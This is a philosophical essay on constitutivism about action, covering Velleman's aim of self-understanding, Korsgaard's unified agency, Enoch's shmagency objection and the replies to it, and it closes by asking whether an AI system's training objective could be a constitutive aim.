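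People do play chess to lose, for instance against a child. Velleman says such a player has a second-order aim, to fail in an attempt to win. He must keep up the attempt, "however insincerely or ineffectually", because otherwise there is no game for him to lose. The child might complain that he is letting her win, but if he starts pushing pieces around aimlessly, she will complain that he isn't playing any more. Katsafanas instead says the player is playing a variant of chess, or a more complex version of it, in which a further aim modifies or overrules the usual one.

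Neither reply is fully satisfactory. If the father leaves his queen where his daughter can take it, and would have left it elsewhere had that been a better way to lose, then he is choosing his moves in order to lose. It is hard to see how he is still trying to win, rather than only appearing to. Katsafanas avoids this difficulty, but if every player who doesn't aim at checkmate is playing a variant, then the claim about chess is partly a decision about what to call chess. That may be harmless for a game with written rules, but it is a more serious problem for action, which has none.

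An activity can also have a standard of success without having a constitutive aim. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (2004) observes that a good contribution to a symposium on a book should address what the book says, but that people contribute without aiming to do this. So a constitutivist, someone who defends this kind of account, has to show that agents are already aiming at something, not just that there is a standard by which we judge all actions.

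Success is itself controversial. If terrorism constitutively aims to achieve a political goal by killing large numbers of civilians, then Success implies that a terrorist has a reason to plant his bomb in a crowded place. Some philosophers reply that an aim generates reasons only for someone who has a reason to have that aim. Others say that rationality only requires people either to take the means to their ends or to give up those ends, so the terrorist could meet the requirement by giving up terrorism. Katsafanas thinks that constitutivists can accept the second view, because an agent can't give up an aim that all action involves and so must take the means to it. The first view is harder for them to accept, because it would require a reason to be an agent at all, but he suggests that it may make no sense to ask for one.

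Singh objects in *What's in an Aim?* that Success assumes what constitutivists set out to explain. If "success" just means achieving one's aim, it is a descriptive term, and calling checkmate a success doesn't show that anyone ought to pursue it. A shared aim would explain why a standard applies to all agents, but not why it has authority over any of them. Katsafanas in effect starts from the normative claim that people who have an aim should try to fulfil it. His argument may still show that this modest claim has surprising consequences. But even if action has a constitutive aim, the aim by itself might explain only what moves agents and leave open what they have reason to do.

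### Belief as the model

Velleman's main model for action is belief, which he thinks has a clearer aim. Believing something involves regarding it as true, whereas desiring it involves regarding it as something to be made true. But people also regard things as true when they assume them for the sake of argument or imagine them. A detective might assume, imagine, or believe that the butler is guilty, and the proposition would be the same each time.

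According to Velleman, assuming, imagining and believing a proposition have different aims. We assume a proposition to explore a possibility, and imagine one to stimulate our desires or satisfy them vicariously. To believe a proposition is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. Signs of truth, such as the butler's fingerprints on the knife, are therefore reasons for belief.

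This aim doesn't have to be an intention of the believer. Someone who hears rain on the roof comes to believe it is raining without trying to form a true belief. Velleman says that a proposition we accept may be "aimed at the truth by our cognitive faculties rather than ourselves", provided that mechanisms whose function is to track the truth regulate our acceptance of it. Such an aim can be constitutive of belief even in people who have never thought about truth.

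It also lets Velleman explain how someone can be indifferent to the truth of his own beliefs. Suppose a man wants to believe that his business is sound, whether or not it is, and so avoids looking at the accounts. He is trying to influence the result of a process that still aims at truth, and seeing the accounts could change his mind. His indifference is second-order, like the father's wish to lose at chess. By contrast, Velleman describes someone with no tendency to accept what seems true about the business as having no beliefs about it, rather than as irrational, so reasons for belief about it don't apply to him.

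Belief-forming mechanisms aren't always accurate. The philosopher Alfred Mele raised with Velleman a psychological model in which people test hypotheses in a way that avoids harmful errors, which may not lead them to the truth. Velleman answers that evolution or education may well have disposed people to be too quick to see predators, or to overestimate their own popularity. He says belief requires only that mechanisms designed to make it true have some influence on it, and a biased belief usually still responds to evidence, unlike an optical illusion.

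Singh reports a dilemma from Nishi Shah that is harder to answer. When someone asks himself whether to believe that it is raining, the question immediately becomes whether it is raining, and only evidence about the weather seems relevant. A disposition towards truth could explain this only if it were strong enough to exclude every other influence, but wishful thinking clearly affects what people believe. A disposition weak enough to allow for wishful thinking doesn't explain why someone who is deliberating can't treat the comfort of a belief as a reason to hold it. By 2005 Velleman had accepted this argument and, writing with Shah, had given up the view that belief has a goal of this kind. Singh suggests that believing something involves committing oneself to its truth, and that belief "aims" at truth only in this sense.

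This retreat matters for action because belief was supposed to be the easier case. Velleman can no longer support the view that action has a goal by citing belief as an example of how a goal creates reasons. The retreat doesn't refute that view, since people plainly pursue goals when they act.

### The falling glass

Velleman compares two catches to find out what makes behaviour an action in the full sense. In the first, a child knocks a glass off the table, and your hand shoots out and catches it before you fully realise that it is falling. Later, an older child picks up the glass and calls, "Here, catch!", and you make the same movement as an intentional action.

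Having a goal can't distinguish the two catches, because both have the goal of saving the glass. Both also come from a desire to save it and a belief about how to do so. On the weak definition of an aim, even the reflex has one, since your hand would have gone elsewhere if the glass had fallen elsewhere. Velleman uses the reflexive catch to argue that Davidson's causal account of acting for a reason describes only motivation, and that people can be motivated without acting for a reason.

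Velleman therefore looks for an additional goal that all actions share. An old answer is that every action aims at the good. If "good" means whatever the agent is aiming at, this is true but doesn't identify a shared goal. If it means something more definite, the answer rules out the possibility of doing what you think is bad because it is bad. He also argues that the shared goal can't be one of the agent's ends, even a very general one, because only someone who is already an agent can have ends. It has to be an aim that a creature can have before it is an agent, and that turns its behaviour into action.

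Velleman suggests that the reflexive catch lacks conscious control. He compares action to work under management, in which one activity directs another. Directing a catch can't itself be a full-blooded action, or it would also need directing, and so on without end. But directing is still something you do, and you can't do it without aiming to. Velleman concludes that the constitutive aim of action is conscious control of one's own behaviour, which he calls autonomy.

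He distinguishes two ways of accepting a truth. You can accept that your hand is moving because you see it move. You can also accept that you are going to move it and thereby make this true, provided you are inclined to do what you accept you will do. In the deliberate catch, the inclination towards conscious control at first holds you back from acting on your desire. Once you have accepted that you will put out your hand to save the glass, the same inclination reinforces the desire, because doing what you accepted puts you in control. You act "after and because you know it", while in the reflexive case you know about the catch only because you have made it.

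If you spelled out your reasoning, it would be that you want to save the glass, that you could save it by putting out your hand, and so that you will put out your hand. On the usual view, the first premise expresses the desire, and the desire moves you. Velleman says the reason is your recognition of the desire, which helps you grasp what you would be doing if you put out your hand. The desire supplies a motive, but the recognition influences you through your inclination towards autonomy. If this is right, considerations that have nothing to do with your desires might influence you in the same way, and the distinction between internal and external reasons would no longer apply.

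Velleman calls these remarks "merely suggestive". On his account, a deliberate catch requires you to accept a proposition about your own behaviour and then act on it, but the catch may take a fraction of a second, which leaves little time to do both. He can allow that skill and reflex determine how you make the catch, as long as you control whether you make it. But an opponent could agree that you control the deliberate catch without agreeing that you were pursuing control.

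### From control to self-understanding

Velleman reprinted the 1996 essay in a 2000 collection with the same title, but in his replies of 2004 he recalls that he had disavowed it in the introduction as "tortured" and "unworkable". His later work makes knowledge the aim. On this view, an agent wants to know what he is doing, so he doesn't do anything until he knows that he is going to do it. His control of his behaviour results from this desire.

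In Katsafanas's reconstruction, Velleman's argument starts from the claim that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. Someone walking to her office doesn't have to watch her feet to know where she is going. According to Velleman, the best explanation is that agents want to know what they are doing, form expectations about what they will do next, and then tend to fulfil those expectations because doing so satisfies this desire. If intentional actions are the behaviours that arise in this way, then a desire for self-knowledge helps produce every action, and action constitutively aims at self-knowledge. The Success principle then gives agents a reason to do what they would understand themselves to be doing. Someone who knows that she wants coffee would understand why she was going to the kitchen for a cup, but not why she was pouring the pot down the sink.

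This knowledge has to explain the act. Velleman says that a reason for an act is a consideration in light of which the act would make sense, in the way an event makes sense to someone who can explain it. If "make sense" meant only that the agent had good reason to act, the definition would be circular. When Jonathan Dancy asked how there could be reasons against an act, Velleman answered that they are considerations that make the act harder to understand. For example, the fact that Dancy doesn't need new shoes is a reason for him not to buy any, because it makes buying them harder to understand. Velleman has also tried to justify the axioms of decision theory in this way, arguing that someone whose preferences satisfy them can give a unified account of what he prefers.

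In *Responses to Critics*, Velleman (2014) illustrates the later view with a person who is crying uncontrollably, then gets a hold of herself and settles down to have a good cry. At first, only grief makes her cry. When she sees what she is crying about, crying makes sense to her, and this understanding helps keep her going. If she could not think of anything to cry about, she would wonder why she was crying and her tears would taper off. Grief is her primary motive throughout. The drive towards self-understanding is a second-order motive, which can only strengthen or oppose the grief.

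Velleman cites decades of social psychology in support. When an experimenter induces people to say something, they often come to believe it, and people who come to attribute an emotion to themselves often start to show it. He regards conscious practical reasoning as a small part of a largely unconscious effort to keep one's behaviour and self-image consistent with each other. The experiments are good evidence that this effort is common, but they don't show that it is present in every action, or that behaviour without it would not be action.

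The new aim also means that the account doesn't supply the universal reason against murder that externalists were hoping for. The standard of intelligibility applies to Allen as it does to everyone, but it may well support murdering his uncle, because the murder would make perfect sense to him given his motives. Velleman accepts that his view doesn't require morality. He thinks that it favours morality indirectly, because people have to make sense to one another as well as to themselves. He compares them to a troupe of improvising actors, who need shared scenarios if their performances are to fit together, and he expects the group's needs to push its way of life towards something like a morality. This might restrain Allen, but only if he cared how his story fitted with other people's.

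### Korsgaard's principle of unified agency

Korsgaard later developed a more ambitious view, in which action has a constitutive principle instead of a constitutive aim. The principle is Kant's Categorical Imperative, which tells people to act only on maxims that they could will as a law for everyone. Katsafanas sets out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. A movement is an action only if it is attributable to the agent as a whole, and not merely to some part of her.
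2. A self-conscious agent can step back from her desires. If she wants to go for a walk and also wants to go on working, she needs a principle for choosing between them, such as "act on the strongest desire" or "do the honourable thing".
3. Her action is attributable to her as a whole only if the principle she chooses by unifies her.
4. The Categorical Imperative is the only principle that fully unifies an agent.
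5. So the Categorical Imperative governs every action, and being governed by it is part of what makes something an action.

If the argument works, it gives Allen a reason not to murder his uncle, provided that the Categorical Imperative forbids murder. The argument also doesn't need the Success principle, because the Categorical Imperative already states what people ought to do. Korsgaard compares action to a house. If someone asks why a house should have a roof, we can answer that the roof lets it give shelter. Someone who then asks why a house should give shelter doesn't understand what a house is.

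The argument is weakest at steps 3 and 4. Suppose a woman always acts on her strongest desire. Korsgaard allows that this principle gives her some unity, and that agents can be more or less unified. If some unity is enough for action, then the woman acts, and the Categorical Imperative hasn't governed what she does. If action requires complete unity, then most of what people do isn't action, and someone could lack complete unity without failing at anything she was trying to do. Korsgaard needs to show that anyone who acts at all is already committed to acting with complete unity. A leaky house is still a house, and we know it is a bad one because we know what houses are for, but whether action has a purpose of this kind is the question at issue.

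### Does action have such an aim?

Peter Railton and Philip Clark asked how there could be bad actions on views of this kind. If the same feature makes behaviour an action and is the standard of success for actions, every action succeeds. Katsafanas replies that an action needs only to aim at the feature, just as a chess player needs only to try for checkmate. Flummer (2011), in *Alien Attributions and the Possibility of Missing the Mark*, claims that Clark's objection still applies to the later version of Velleman's theory. The theory does seem vulnerable to it, because the deliberate catch became an action when you knew what you were doing, not merely when you tried to know. Velleman answers that self-understanding comes in degrees, so an action may need a little of it and a better action has more.

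But this answer creates another problem. For more intelligible actions to be better ones, Velleman needs people to desire as much self-knowledge as possible. The fact that people know what they are doing when they act supports at most a desire for some. A person can aim to know something about quantum physics and be content with a popular book. Similarly, someone might want to know that he is making breakfast but have no interest in a deeper account of why he lives as he does. Katsafanas considers this a severe problem, and argues that both Velleman and Korsgaard start from a thin notion of action that nearly everyone accepts but end up relying on a much richer one. He compares this to defining driving as operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws. It would then be easy to show that all drivers have a reason to stop at red lights, but only because the definition already included it.

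Clark later objects that actions need not all share a single aim. In *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, he discusses Velleman's claim that a motive of self-understanding is built into the practical point of view. Someone looking for her keys must aim to find them, but she doesn't need a general aim of finding whatever she looks for. Likewise, Clark says, when he makes shrimp Alfredo, he may aim to understand what he is doing in making that dish. If that is enough to make his cooking an action, then each action can have its own aim, and no single motive has to be present in all of them.

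Velleman replies that Clark's aim comes too late. Before Clark decides to cook, he may be choosing between making dinner and going out, and he wants to do whichever makes more sense. An aim that concerned only shrimp Alfredo couldn't guide that choice. Searching is different, he says, because someone who hasn't yet decided to look for her keys may have no aim of finding them. But as soon as the question of doing something arises, an agent already has the aim of doing it only if it makes sense. A general aim is also easier to explain, because we can see it as our wish to understand the world, applied to ourselves.

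This shows that the aim has to cover all the options the agent is considering. It doesn't quite show that the aim has to cover everything she will ever do, since she might form a new aim for each choice. Clark's point therefore still counts against a single motive that lasts throughout an agent's life, but it counts less against a common standard. Every chess player aims to checkmate a particular opponent in a particular game, yet chess still has one object. If every choice came with an aim of making sense, the standard would be equally general, whether or not one lasting drive lay behind it.

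One can also doubt that self-understanding is the right aim, or that the nature of action sets any standard for reasons at all. Kieran Setiya agrees with Velleman that an agent's beliefs about what she is doing are part of her intention, but he denies that standards of practical reason follow from this. Someone can know that she is making coffee, and this knowledge can be part of her making it, without her wanting to understand herself. If knowing what one is doing is just part of intending to do it, there is less need to posit a desire for self-understanding to explain that knowledge.

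Katsafanas himself proposes two other constitutive aims. He argues that when people deliberate, they aim to act in ways they approve of and would still approve of if they knew more about their motives. He also follows Nietzsche in holding that human drives are aimed at activity as well as results, so people look for obstacles to overcome. A chess player wants checkmate, but she would be disappointed if her opponent resigned after one move. The second proposal depends on facts about human motivation, so even if his theory is right about people, it might not apply to agents without such drives.

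Each of these theories starts from a plausible claim about action, but they reach different conclusions about what all actions have in common. They could all be right, since action might have several constitutive aims, but it seems more likely that at least some of the inferences from these claims to an aim are unsound. So far, the argument that action aims at self-understanding rests largely on the claim that this aim best explains how people know what they are doing.

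Mele made the related complaint that Velleman considers only "full-blooded" actions. Velleman agrees that he does. He thinks the word "action" applies to whatever is close enough to certain paradigm cases, and that philosophers should begin with those. This protects his theory from counterexamples like the reflexive catch and absent-minded gum-chewing, but it also narrows his claim. People do many things on purpose without much thought about what they are doing or why, and on his view the constitutive aim may be faint or missing in these cases. David Enoch has asked why anyone should care about being a full-blooded agent if being something slightly less would be just as good.

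## The circularity problem and the replies to it

Constitutivists look for an aim that all actions share, partly because a simpler account of practical reasoning seems circular. The simpler account says that practical reasoning is for working out what we have reason to do. Velleman argues that this is empty, because we can't explain what a reason is unless we already know what practical reasoning is for. Constitutivists try to break this circle of definition by supplying a definite aim. Critics then ask why anyone should pursue that aim, and any reason a constitutivist offers seems to come from the aim itself, which would make the justification circular too.

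The circle of definition concerns what an agent's reasons are, while the circle of justification concerns whether those reasons have any authority over her. A theory could avoid one circle without avoiding the other. For instance, the rules of chess define checkmate, but they don't show that anyone should try to achieve it.

### The circle of definition

Suppose that Nora has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and someone then offers her a ticket to a concert on the same day. She has to work out what to do. Her reasoning can go well or badly, so it must have an object, meaning a goal by which we can judge whether it has succeeded. If we say that its object is to act for reasons, Velleman's objection runs roughly as follows:

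1. A reason for an act is something that justifies the act.
2. To justify an act is to show that it is correct, so there can be no justification without a standard of correctness.
3. An act is correct, as an outcome of practical reasoning, if it achieves the object of practical reasoning.
4. The object of practical reasoning is to act for reasons.
5. So an act is correct if there are reasons for it, and there are reasons for it if something shows that it is correct.

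The five steps don't help Nora decide what to do on Saturday. If helping her friend is the correct act, her promise may be a reason to help, because it shows that helping is correct. If going to the concert is correct, the quality of the music may likewise be a reason to go. The steps are consistent with either, and also with the view that only cruel acts are correct. They are like the equation x = x, which doesn't help us find x because every number satisfies it.

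Velleman finds the same circularity in the proposal that practical reasoning aims at rational action. A rational act, in the general sense, is one that competent practical reasoning would produce. Competence is a disposition to succeed, and reasoning succeeds when it achieves its object. If that object is rational action, the account defines rational action in terms of itself. Velleman compares this to teaching someone a game by telling him that the object is to make a competent showing.

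Velleman argues that these proposals go wrong because they give practical reasoning a formal object but no substantive one. A formal object is a goal stated only in terms of success in the enterprise itself, while a substantive object can be stated without relying on the idea of success in that enterprise.

The formal object of a hunt is the quarry, because "the quarry" means whatever the hunters are hunting. If two people are told only to hunt the quarry, and one brings back a rabbit and the other a pheasant, nobody can say which of them has succeeded. A game whose only object is "winning" has the same defect. If a child gives her brother some counters and tells him only that the aim is to win, no move is better than any other, and neither child can ever win. Chess avoids the problem because its rules define checkmate by the positions of the pieces, with the king under attack and unable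 to escape. Once the players have that substantive object, they can use "winning" as a name for achieving it.

Velleman thinks reasoning about what to believe has a substantive object, truth, because we can explain what makes a belief true without mentioning success in reasoning. Some pragmatists disagree and define truth as whatever rational inquiry would eventually arrive at. Velleman objects that inquiry would then be like the game whose only object is winning.

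The argument requires practical reasoning to have a substantive object, but doesn't require Nora to be able to state that object. People often learn a game by watching, and can tell a good move from a bad one before they could define the game's object. Velleman adds that reasons could not influence an agent who had no criterion for recognising them. Anyone who thinks we recognise reasons case by case would dispute this further claim.

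### What to do, the best thing and the good

Other familiar descriptions of practical reasoning are also either formal or controversial. One is "figuring out what to do". If this means arriving at some act or other, it is wrong, because Nora could then succeed by doing the first thing that came into her head. Velleman says ending in an act may be what makes reasoning practical, but the point is to end in some acts and not others. If "what to do" means the correct thing to do, the description is only formal. Reasoning with only that aim would be like a search whose sole object was to figure out where to look.

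"Figuring out the best thing to do" may be no more informative, because "the best thing" may just mean the act that meets the standard for this very reasoning, whatever that standard is. It may instead mean the act that contributes most to the agent's welfare, or to everyone's. These are substantive standards, and they may give different answers, since the concert might be better for Nora and the house move better overall. Someone who proposes either one has to justify using welfare as the standard and explain why that person's or group's welfare is the one that counts.

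The same distinction applies to the old doctrine that every action aims at the good. Velleman's example is Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who makes evil his good. Satan aims at the good only in the formal sense that doing evil will make his plans a success.

### Ways out of the circle

The most direct reply to the circularity problem is to name a substantive object, such as happiness or keeping promises, and say that everyone ought to care about it. This claim needs justification, and Velleman doubts that an analysis of the concept of a reason could provide it. Similarly, we can't deduce from the concept of winning that the object of chess is checkmate. Replacing the goal with a procedure for good reasoning wouldn't help, because the procedure would also need justification.

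Michael Smith, one of the philosophers Katsafanas surveys, proposes a method for this task. He suggests that being fully rational includes having certain desires, and tentatively includes a desire that there be as much happiness as possible. To identify these desires, we compare our judgements about what reason requires in particular cases with our general principles, and adjust both until they fit. This is a sensible way to choose among substantive objects, but it starts from judgements about what reason requires, so we can't use it to show someone who lacks them why they should accept the result.

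Velleman himself proposes to find a substantive aim that is necessary for agency, so that someone without it would not be even an irrational agent. He then does not need to claim that everyone ought to have the aim. But this seems to leave open whether anyone should be an agent, and the circle of justification begins with that question.

Another reply is that practical reasoning aims at satisfying the agent's own desires. This object is substantive, because we can say what Nora wants without mentioning success in reasoning, and it doesn't require anyone to want anything in particular. Korsgaard points out that it still presupposes the norm that people should take the means to their ends. Velleman accepts this but thinks that norm is easier to defend than a list of things everyone should care about. The reply also faces the usual objection to internalism, that if Nora cares about music and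 not about her friend, she has no reason to help with the move.

Sharon Street's version of this view, as Katsafanas describes it, starts from what people value, not just what they want. Someone who values an end also values what they know to be the necessary means to it, and has a wide range of emotions about it. On Street's account, a claim about reasons is true for a person if it follows from what they value, and the only general requirement is that their values cohere. However, Street defines valuing as taking oneself to have a reason, so her explanation of reasons uses the concept of a reason. She avoids this circularity only if we can recognise valuing in some other way, perhaps by how it guides a person's choices and feelings.

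Velleman reads Kant as using the concept of a reason to identify what is not a reason. On this reading, an agent may act on any consideration that could be a reason without contradiction. In Kant's best-known example, a man needs money and considers borrowing it on a false promise to repay. If his need were a reason to do this, it would be a reason for anyone in need. But if everyone in need made false promises to repay, nobody would believe them, and the promises would no longer get anyone money. His need therefore can't be a reason to make one. The argument relies only on the idea that a reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same position, and makes no claim about what people should want.

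Velleman compares this to hunting for anything except what could not possibly be a quarry, and allows that the concept of a reason may be able to play such a modest role. It might even settle Nora's case, since promises would be worthless if preferring to do something else were always a reason to break them. But if she had made no promise and were choosing between a concert and a walk, the test would permit both without favouring either. The test may also exclude too much. Someone might shop on Tuesday mornings because the shop is quiet then. If everyone did this, the shop would no longer be quiet, yet there is nothing wrong with his reason. A Kantian can say that his real reason is to shop whenever the shop is quiet, which everyone could act on. But then the result depends on how we describe the reason.

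The last reply is to stop trying to define reasons. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), treat the idea of a reason as primitive, meaning that we can't explain it in other terms. Scanlon says that a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of something, and that if someone asks how it counts in favour, we can only answer that it provides a reason. He offers this as a restatement rather than a definition, so the charge of circular definition doesn't apply.

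This position denies step 3 of the argument. If reasons are primitive, the reasons in favour of an act make it correct, and practical reasoning tries to find them. A person can look for yellow things even if nobody can define "yellow", because "yellow" doesn't mean "whatever I am looking for". Likewise, if "reason" doesn't mean "whatever helps practical reasoning succeed", then acting for reasons is a substantive object by Velleman's own definition. The circularity is therefore a problem only for accounts that explain reasons by their contribution to success in practical reasoning and then explain success by reasons, and it doesn't prove that reasons depend on an aim.

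Primitivism also faces objections, which Katsafanas traces to J. L. Mackie and Bernard Williams. Mackie argued that a situation with a demand for action built into it would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. Williams asked how a fact with no connection to a person's motives could explain what that person does. Scanlon replies that truths about reasons, like truths of mathematics, don't require strange objects, and that a rational person who judges that she has a reason to do something can be moved by that judgement. These replies are serious, but accepting them means giving up hope of explaining what makes anything a reason, and that hope was the attraction of looking for a constitutive aim.

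### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) argues that even if a constitutivist found a substantive aim that all agents share, this would not show that anyone ought to pursue it. He imagines someone who accepts the whole theory but is unmoved by it and asks why he should be an agent. This person would be happy to be a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim that makes someone an agent, and to perform "shmactions" instead of actions.

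The comparison with games makes this look like a fair question. Katsafanas imagines two people who seem to be playing chess but move their rooks diagonally. If we tell them that they are breaking the rules, they can answer that they are playing a slightly different game, which he calls "shmess". To show that they ought to play chess instead, we would need a reason that doesn't come from the rules of chess.

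The constitutivist seems to face a dilemma. If the reason to be an agent comes from the aim of agency, then the argument is circular, and the shmagent, who lacks that aim, has no cause to accept it. If the reason comes from somewhere else, then the aim of agency doesn't explain all reasons. Without a reason to be an agent, the theory would yield only conditional claims, such as "if you have a reason to be an agent, then you have a reason to do this". Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, thinks the objection is powerful because it grants the constitutivist so much. Enoch is willing to accept that agency has a constitutive aim and that norms follow from it, and he can still ask what reason there is to be an agent.

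One reply is that shmactions are impossible. Katsafanas says that by "action" constitutivists mean intentional activity, so a shmaction would have to be an intentional activity that was not an intentional activity. This reply works only if the theory is about intentional activity in general. If it is about some richer kind of action, such as behaviour guided by a desire for self-understanding, a person might avoid that kind and still do many things intentionally.

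### The inescapability reply

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, argues that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency has a wider jurisdiction than any other activity. Someone playing chess is also acting, and so is someone who has left the board and is wondering what to do next. Second, agency is closed under reflection. A player can stop playing while she considers whether chess is worth her time, but considering whether to be an agent is itself an exercise of agency, because it involves weighing reasons for doing something.

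Ferrero accepts that people can stop being agents, as when they fall asleep or lose consciousness, sometimes on purpose. But someone deciding whether to have a general anaesthetic is still looking for a good enough reason, and if she decides to have it, she must remain an agent long enough to arrange it. The shmagent claims to be indifferent to the standards of agency, but she is not. Ferrero concludes that there is no position from which the shmagent could make his challenge, because if he asks for reasons and argues about them, he is already doing what agents do, and otherwise he is not taking part in the argument.

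This is a good answer to a shmagent who argues, but the objection may not depend on a shmagent making it. Nobody can truthfully say "I am dead", but it doesn't follow that everyone is alive. Similarly, even if nobody can demand a reason for being an agent without acting as an agent, there may still be no such reason.

Ferrero also points out that the objection leads to a regress. Someone choosing between agency and shmagency must do so from a standpoint outside both, which Ferrero calls "uberagency". But uberagency would have its own standards, and we could imagine someone indifferent to those, and so on without end. So if the objection succeeds, no activity's constitutive standards could bind people unconditionally. This may also be a reason to doubt the demand that a source of reasons be backed by a further reason, because if every source needs one, there can be no ultimate source.

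In a later paper, Enoch objected that we can't infer that people should do something from the fact that they can't avoid doing it. Silverstein gives the example of someone falling from a great height. He can't stop, so it is pointless to ask whether he should be falling. Katsafanas replies that constitutivists start from an unavoidable aim rather than a mere event. A man who trips by accident has neither succeeded nor failed, but an actor who means to trip can do it well or badly. On Katsafanas's view, any aim generates reasons, so even an alcoholic who aims to have another drink has some reason to have one, though his other aims may outweigh it. Inescapability explains only why everyone has the reasons that come from the constitutive aim.

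This answers Enoch's objection as he stated it, but it also means that the aim's authority comes entirely from the principle that aims generate reasons, and not at all from the aim's inescapability. Singh thinks constitutivists have presupposed this principle without explaining it. He notes that philosophers still dispute whether even the requirement to take the means to one's ends has authority.

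### Two ways to ask the question

Silverstein defends constitutivism but denies that agency is inescapable. Korsgaard has called agency "our plight", arguing that even choosing not to act is a kind of action. Silverstein answers that being in his office is also his plight as long as he is there. He can leave only by doing something in the office, such as standing up, but he can still leave, and he can sensibly ask whether to stay.

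Silverstein follows Velleman in distinguishing two versions of the shmagent's question. In the internal version, an agent asks whether to go on being one. People face this question when they consider taking a nap or having a third martini, and a soldier may face it when he considers throwing himself on a grenade to save his comrades. The norms of agency can settle such questions, and sometimes they favour ceasing to be an agent. Enoch suggests that such a norm would undermine itself. Silverstein disagrees, and he seems to be right, since a standard can favour an act that puts someone beyond its reach. For example, good manners may require a chess player in a hopeless position to resign, although the manners of play no longer apply to her once the game is over.

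In the external version, the person asking is not an agent, so he isn't engaged in practical reasoning or looking for a reason for acting. Velleman describes him as trying to make an "autonomish shmoice" between "alternatoids". Silverstein concludes that it makes sense to ask what our reasons are only from the point of view of agency, so the norm that governs agency leaves no question about reasons unanswered.

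This reply works only if the circle of definition has already been solved. If reasons for acting just are considerations that bear on the aim of agency, then any reason to have that aim must rely on the aim itself. But a hedonist could equally say that reasons just are facts about pleasure, so nobody can coherently ask for a reason to care about pleasure that has nothing to do with pleasure. The two replies have the same form but rest on incompatible accounts of reasons, so the form can't show which account is correct. Enoch's question is therefore still a fair way to doubt that a constitutivist has identified reasons correctly, even if nobody could ask it from outside agency.

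Paakkunainen (2018) replies in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that agency could in principle ground authoritative reasons for agents even if there were no reason to be an agent. Parenthood offers a parallel. A man who had no reason to become a father, and even good reasons not to, still has a reason to feed his child. So a role can give someone reasons even if he had no reason to take it on. Chess, however, does seem to give players reasons only if they had a reason to play, and the father's reason may come from the child's need for food rather than from his role. The parallel removes one argument against constitutivism, but constitutivists still have to explain why agency is more like parenthood than like chess.

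### Whether the aim validates itself

Velleman has also argued that the aim of self-understanding is self-validating. Roughly, an agent who wonders whether to accept this aim has to decide by considering what it would make sense for her to do. If it makes sense for her to accept the aim, the aim meets its own standard, and she doesn't need a further reason from outside it. Ferrero, more cautiously, says that agents must use the standards of agency when they assess agency, but that this doesn't guarantee a favourable verdict.

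A favourable verdict would not prove much. Suppose a man always does whatever will bring him the most power. If he uses that standard to decide whether to go on living this way, he may well find that he should. This shows that his aim is stable when he reflects on it, but it gives nobody else a reason to think the aim is good. An unfavourable verdict would matter more, because the aim's own reasons would then count against accepting it.

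The verdict does seem unfavourable in one case. Consider a woman who sincerely believes that nothing matters except the total amount of happiness. On Velleman's theory, she deliberates correctly if she does and thinks what makes sense for someone with her character and convictions. It makes sense for her to regard self-understanding as unimportant in itself. She may grant that it is useful, since people who understand themselves may do more good, but she will deny that it is what makes anything a reason. By deliberating correctly according to Velleman's standard, she comes to regard that standard as unjustified.

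Velleman could reply that the aim still guides her, even as she rejects it. But this makes it harder for him to keep what was attractive about internalism. Internalists commonly hold that a desire gives someone no reasons if he is alienated from it, as an unwilling addict is alienated from his desire for a drug. The woman is alienated from the aim of self-understanding in much the same way. Velleman would have to say either that an aim she disowns gives her reasons or that the aim doesn't give reasons to every agent. Silverstein avoids this choice because he thinks the norm of agency needs no validation, even from itself. His position then rests entirely on his claim about the connection between agency and reasons, which the woman can also dispute.

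### One aim for every agent

The inescapability and self-validation replies both depend on every agent having the same aim. In *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, Clark objects that each action might instead have its own aim of making sense. On his view, Velleman's theory makes the aim inescapable only locally, for each action in turn, whereas a source of reasons common to all agents would have to be inescapable globally.

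A general wish for success doesn't explain why someone searches for things. Someone who expects to search will want her searches to succeed, and perhaps everyone who searches has this wish. But she has it because she expects to search, so it can't be what leads her to do so. A general wish for one's actions to make sense might likewise result from many particular aims rather than produce them.

Even if all agents shared the aim, they might not share any reasons. Clark notes that what makes an act intelligible could always depend on desires that differ from one agent to another. Allen's desires, for example, would make murdering his uncle intelligible to him. Clark therefore takes Velleman to claim only that a shared aim makes reasons that hold for everyone possible.

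Clark suggests that Velleman could fall back on human nature. Velleman says that human beings can't help trying to understand themselves, except briefly, when they are asleep, daydreaming or absorbed in what they are doing. If so, the demands of practical reason might hold for all human beings but not for every possible agent. Velleman would still have to show that a single motive underlies people's particular efforts to make sense of what they do, and that some of their reasons depend on that motive alone.

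## Whether a training objective can be a constitutive aim

Velleman could appeal to human nature, which a trained system doesn't share. The system does have a training objective, which influenced every parameter that training changed. If such a system has an aim simply because of what it is, the training objective is an obvious candidate. Two other candidates are the aim of whatever activity the system is engaged in and an aim of acting in character, which resembles Velleman's aim of self-understanding.

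To be constitutive of action, any of these would have to meet Katsafanas's two conditions: every action has the aim, and having it is part of what makes something an action. Katsafanas and Velleman use this idea to explain human action and don't discuss training, so applying it to trained systems goes beyond their claims.

### Reward and loss

Reward does not meet the first condition. The bandit policy kept pulling the left arm after the rewards had moved to the right arm, so its pulls did not aim at reward, even though reward had produced the policy.

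A defender of reward could answer that the bandit's pulls are mere outputs, and that genuine actions do aim at reward. Aiming at reward would then have to be part of what makes an output an action. But developers may train a chess network on wins, a coding system on test results and a language model on prediction loss. If behaviour had to aim at test results to count as action, the chess network and most people would never act. Velleman similarly argues that executives can manage a company's work without trying to maximise profit, so pursuing profit is not part of what makes something management.

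The defender could instead say that each system aims at its own training objective. This covers every trained system, but it gives them no goal in common, and the bandit policy is still a counterexample.

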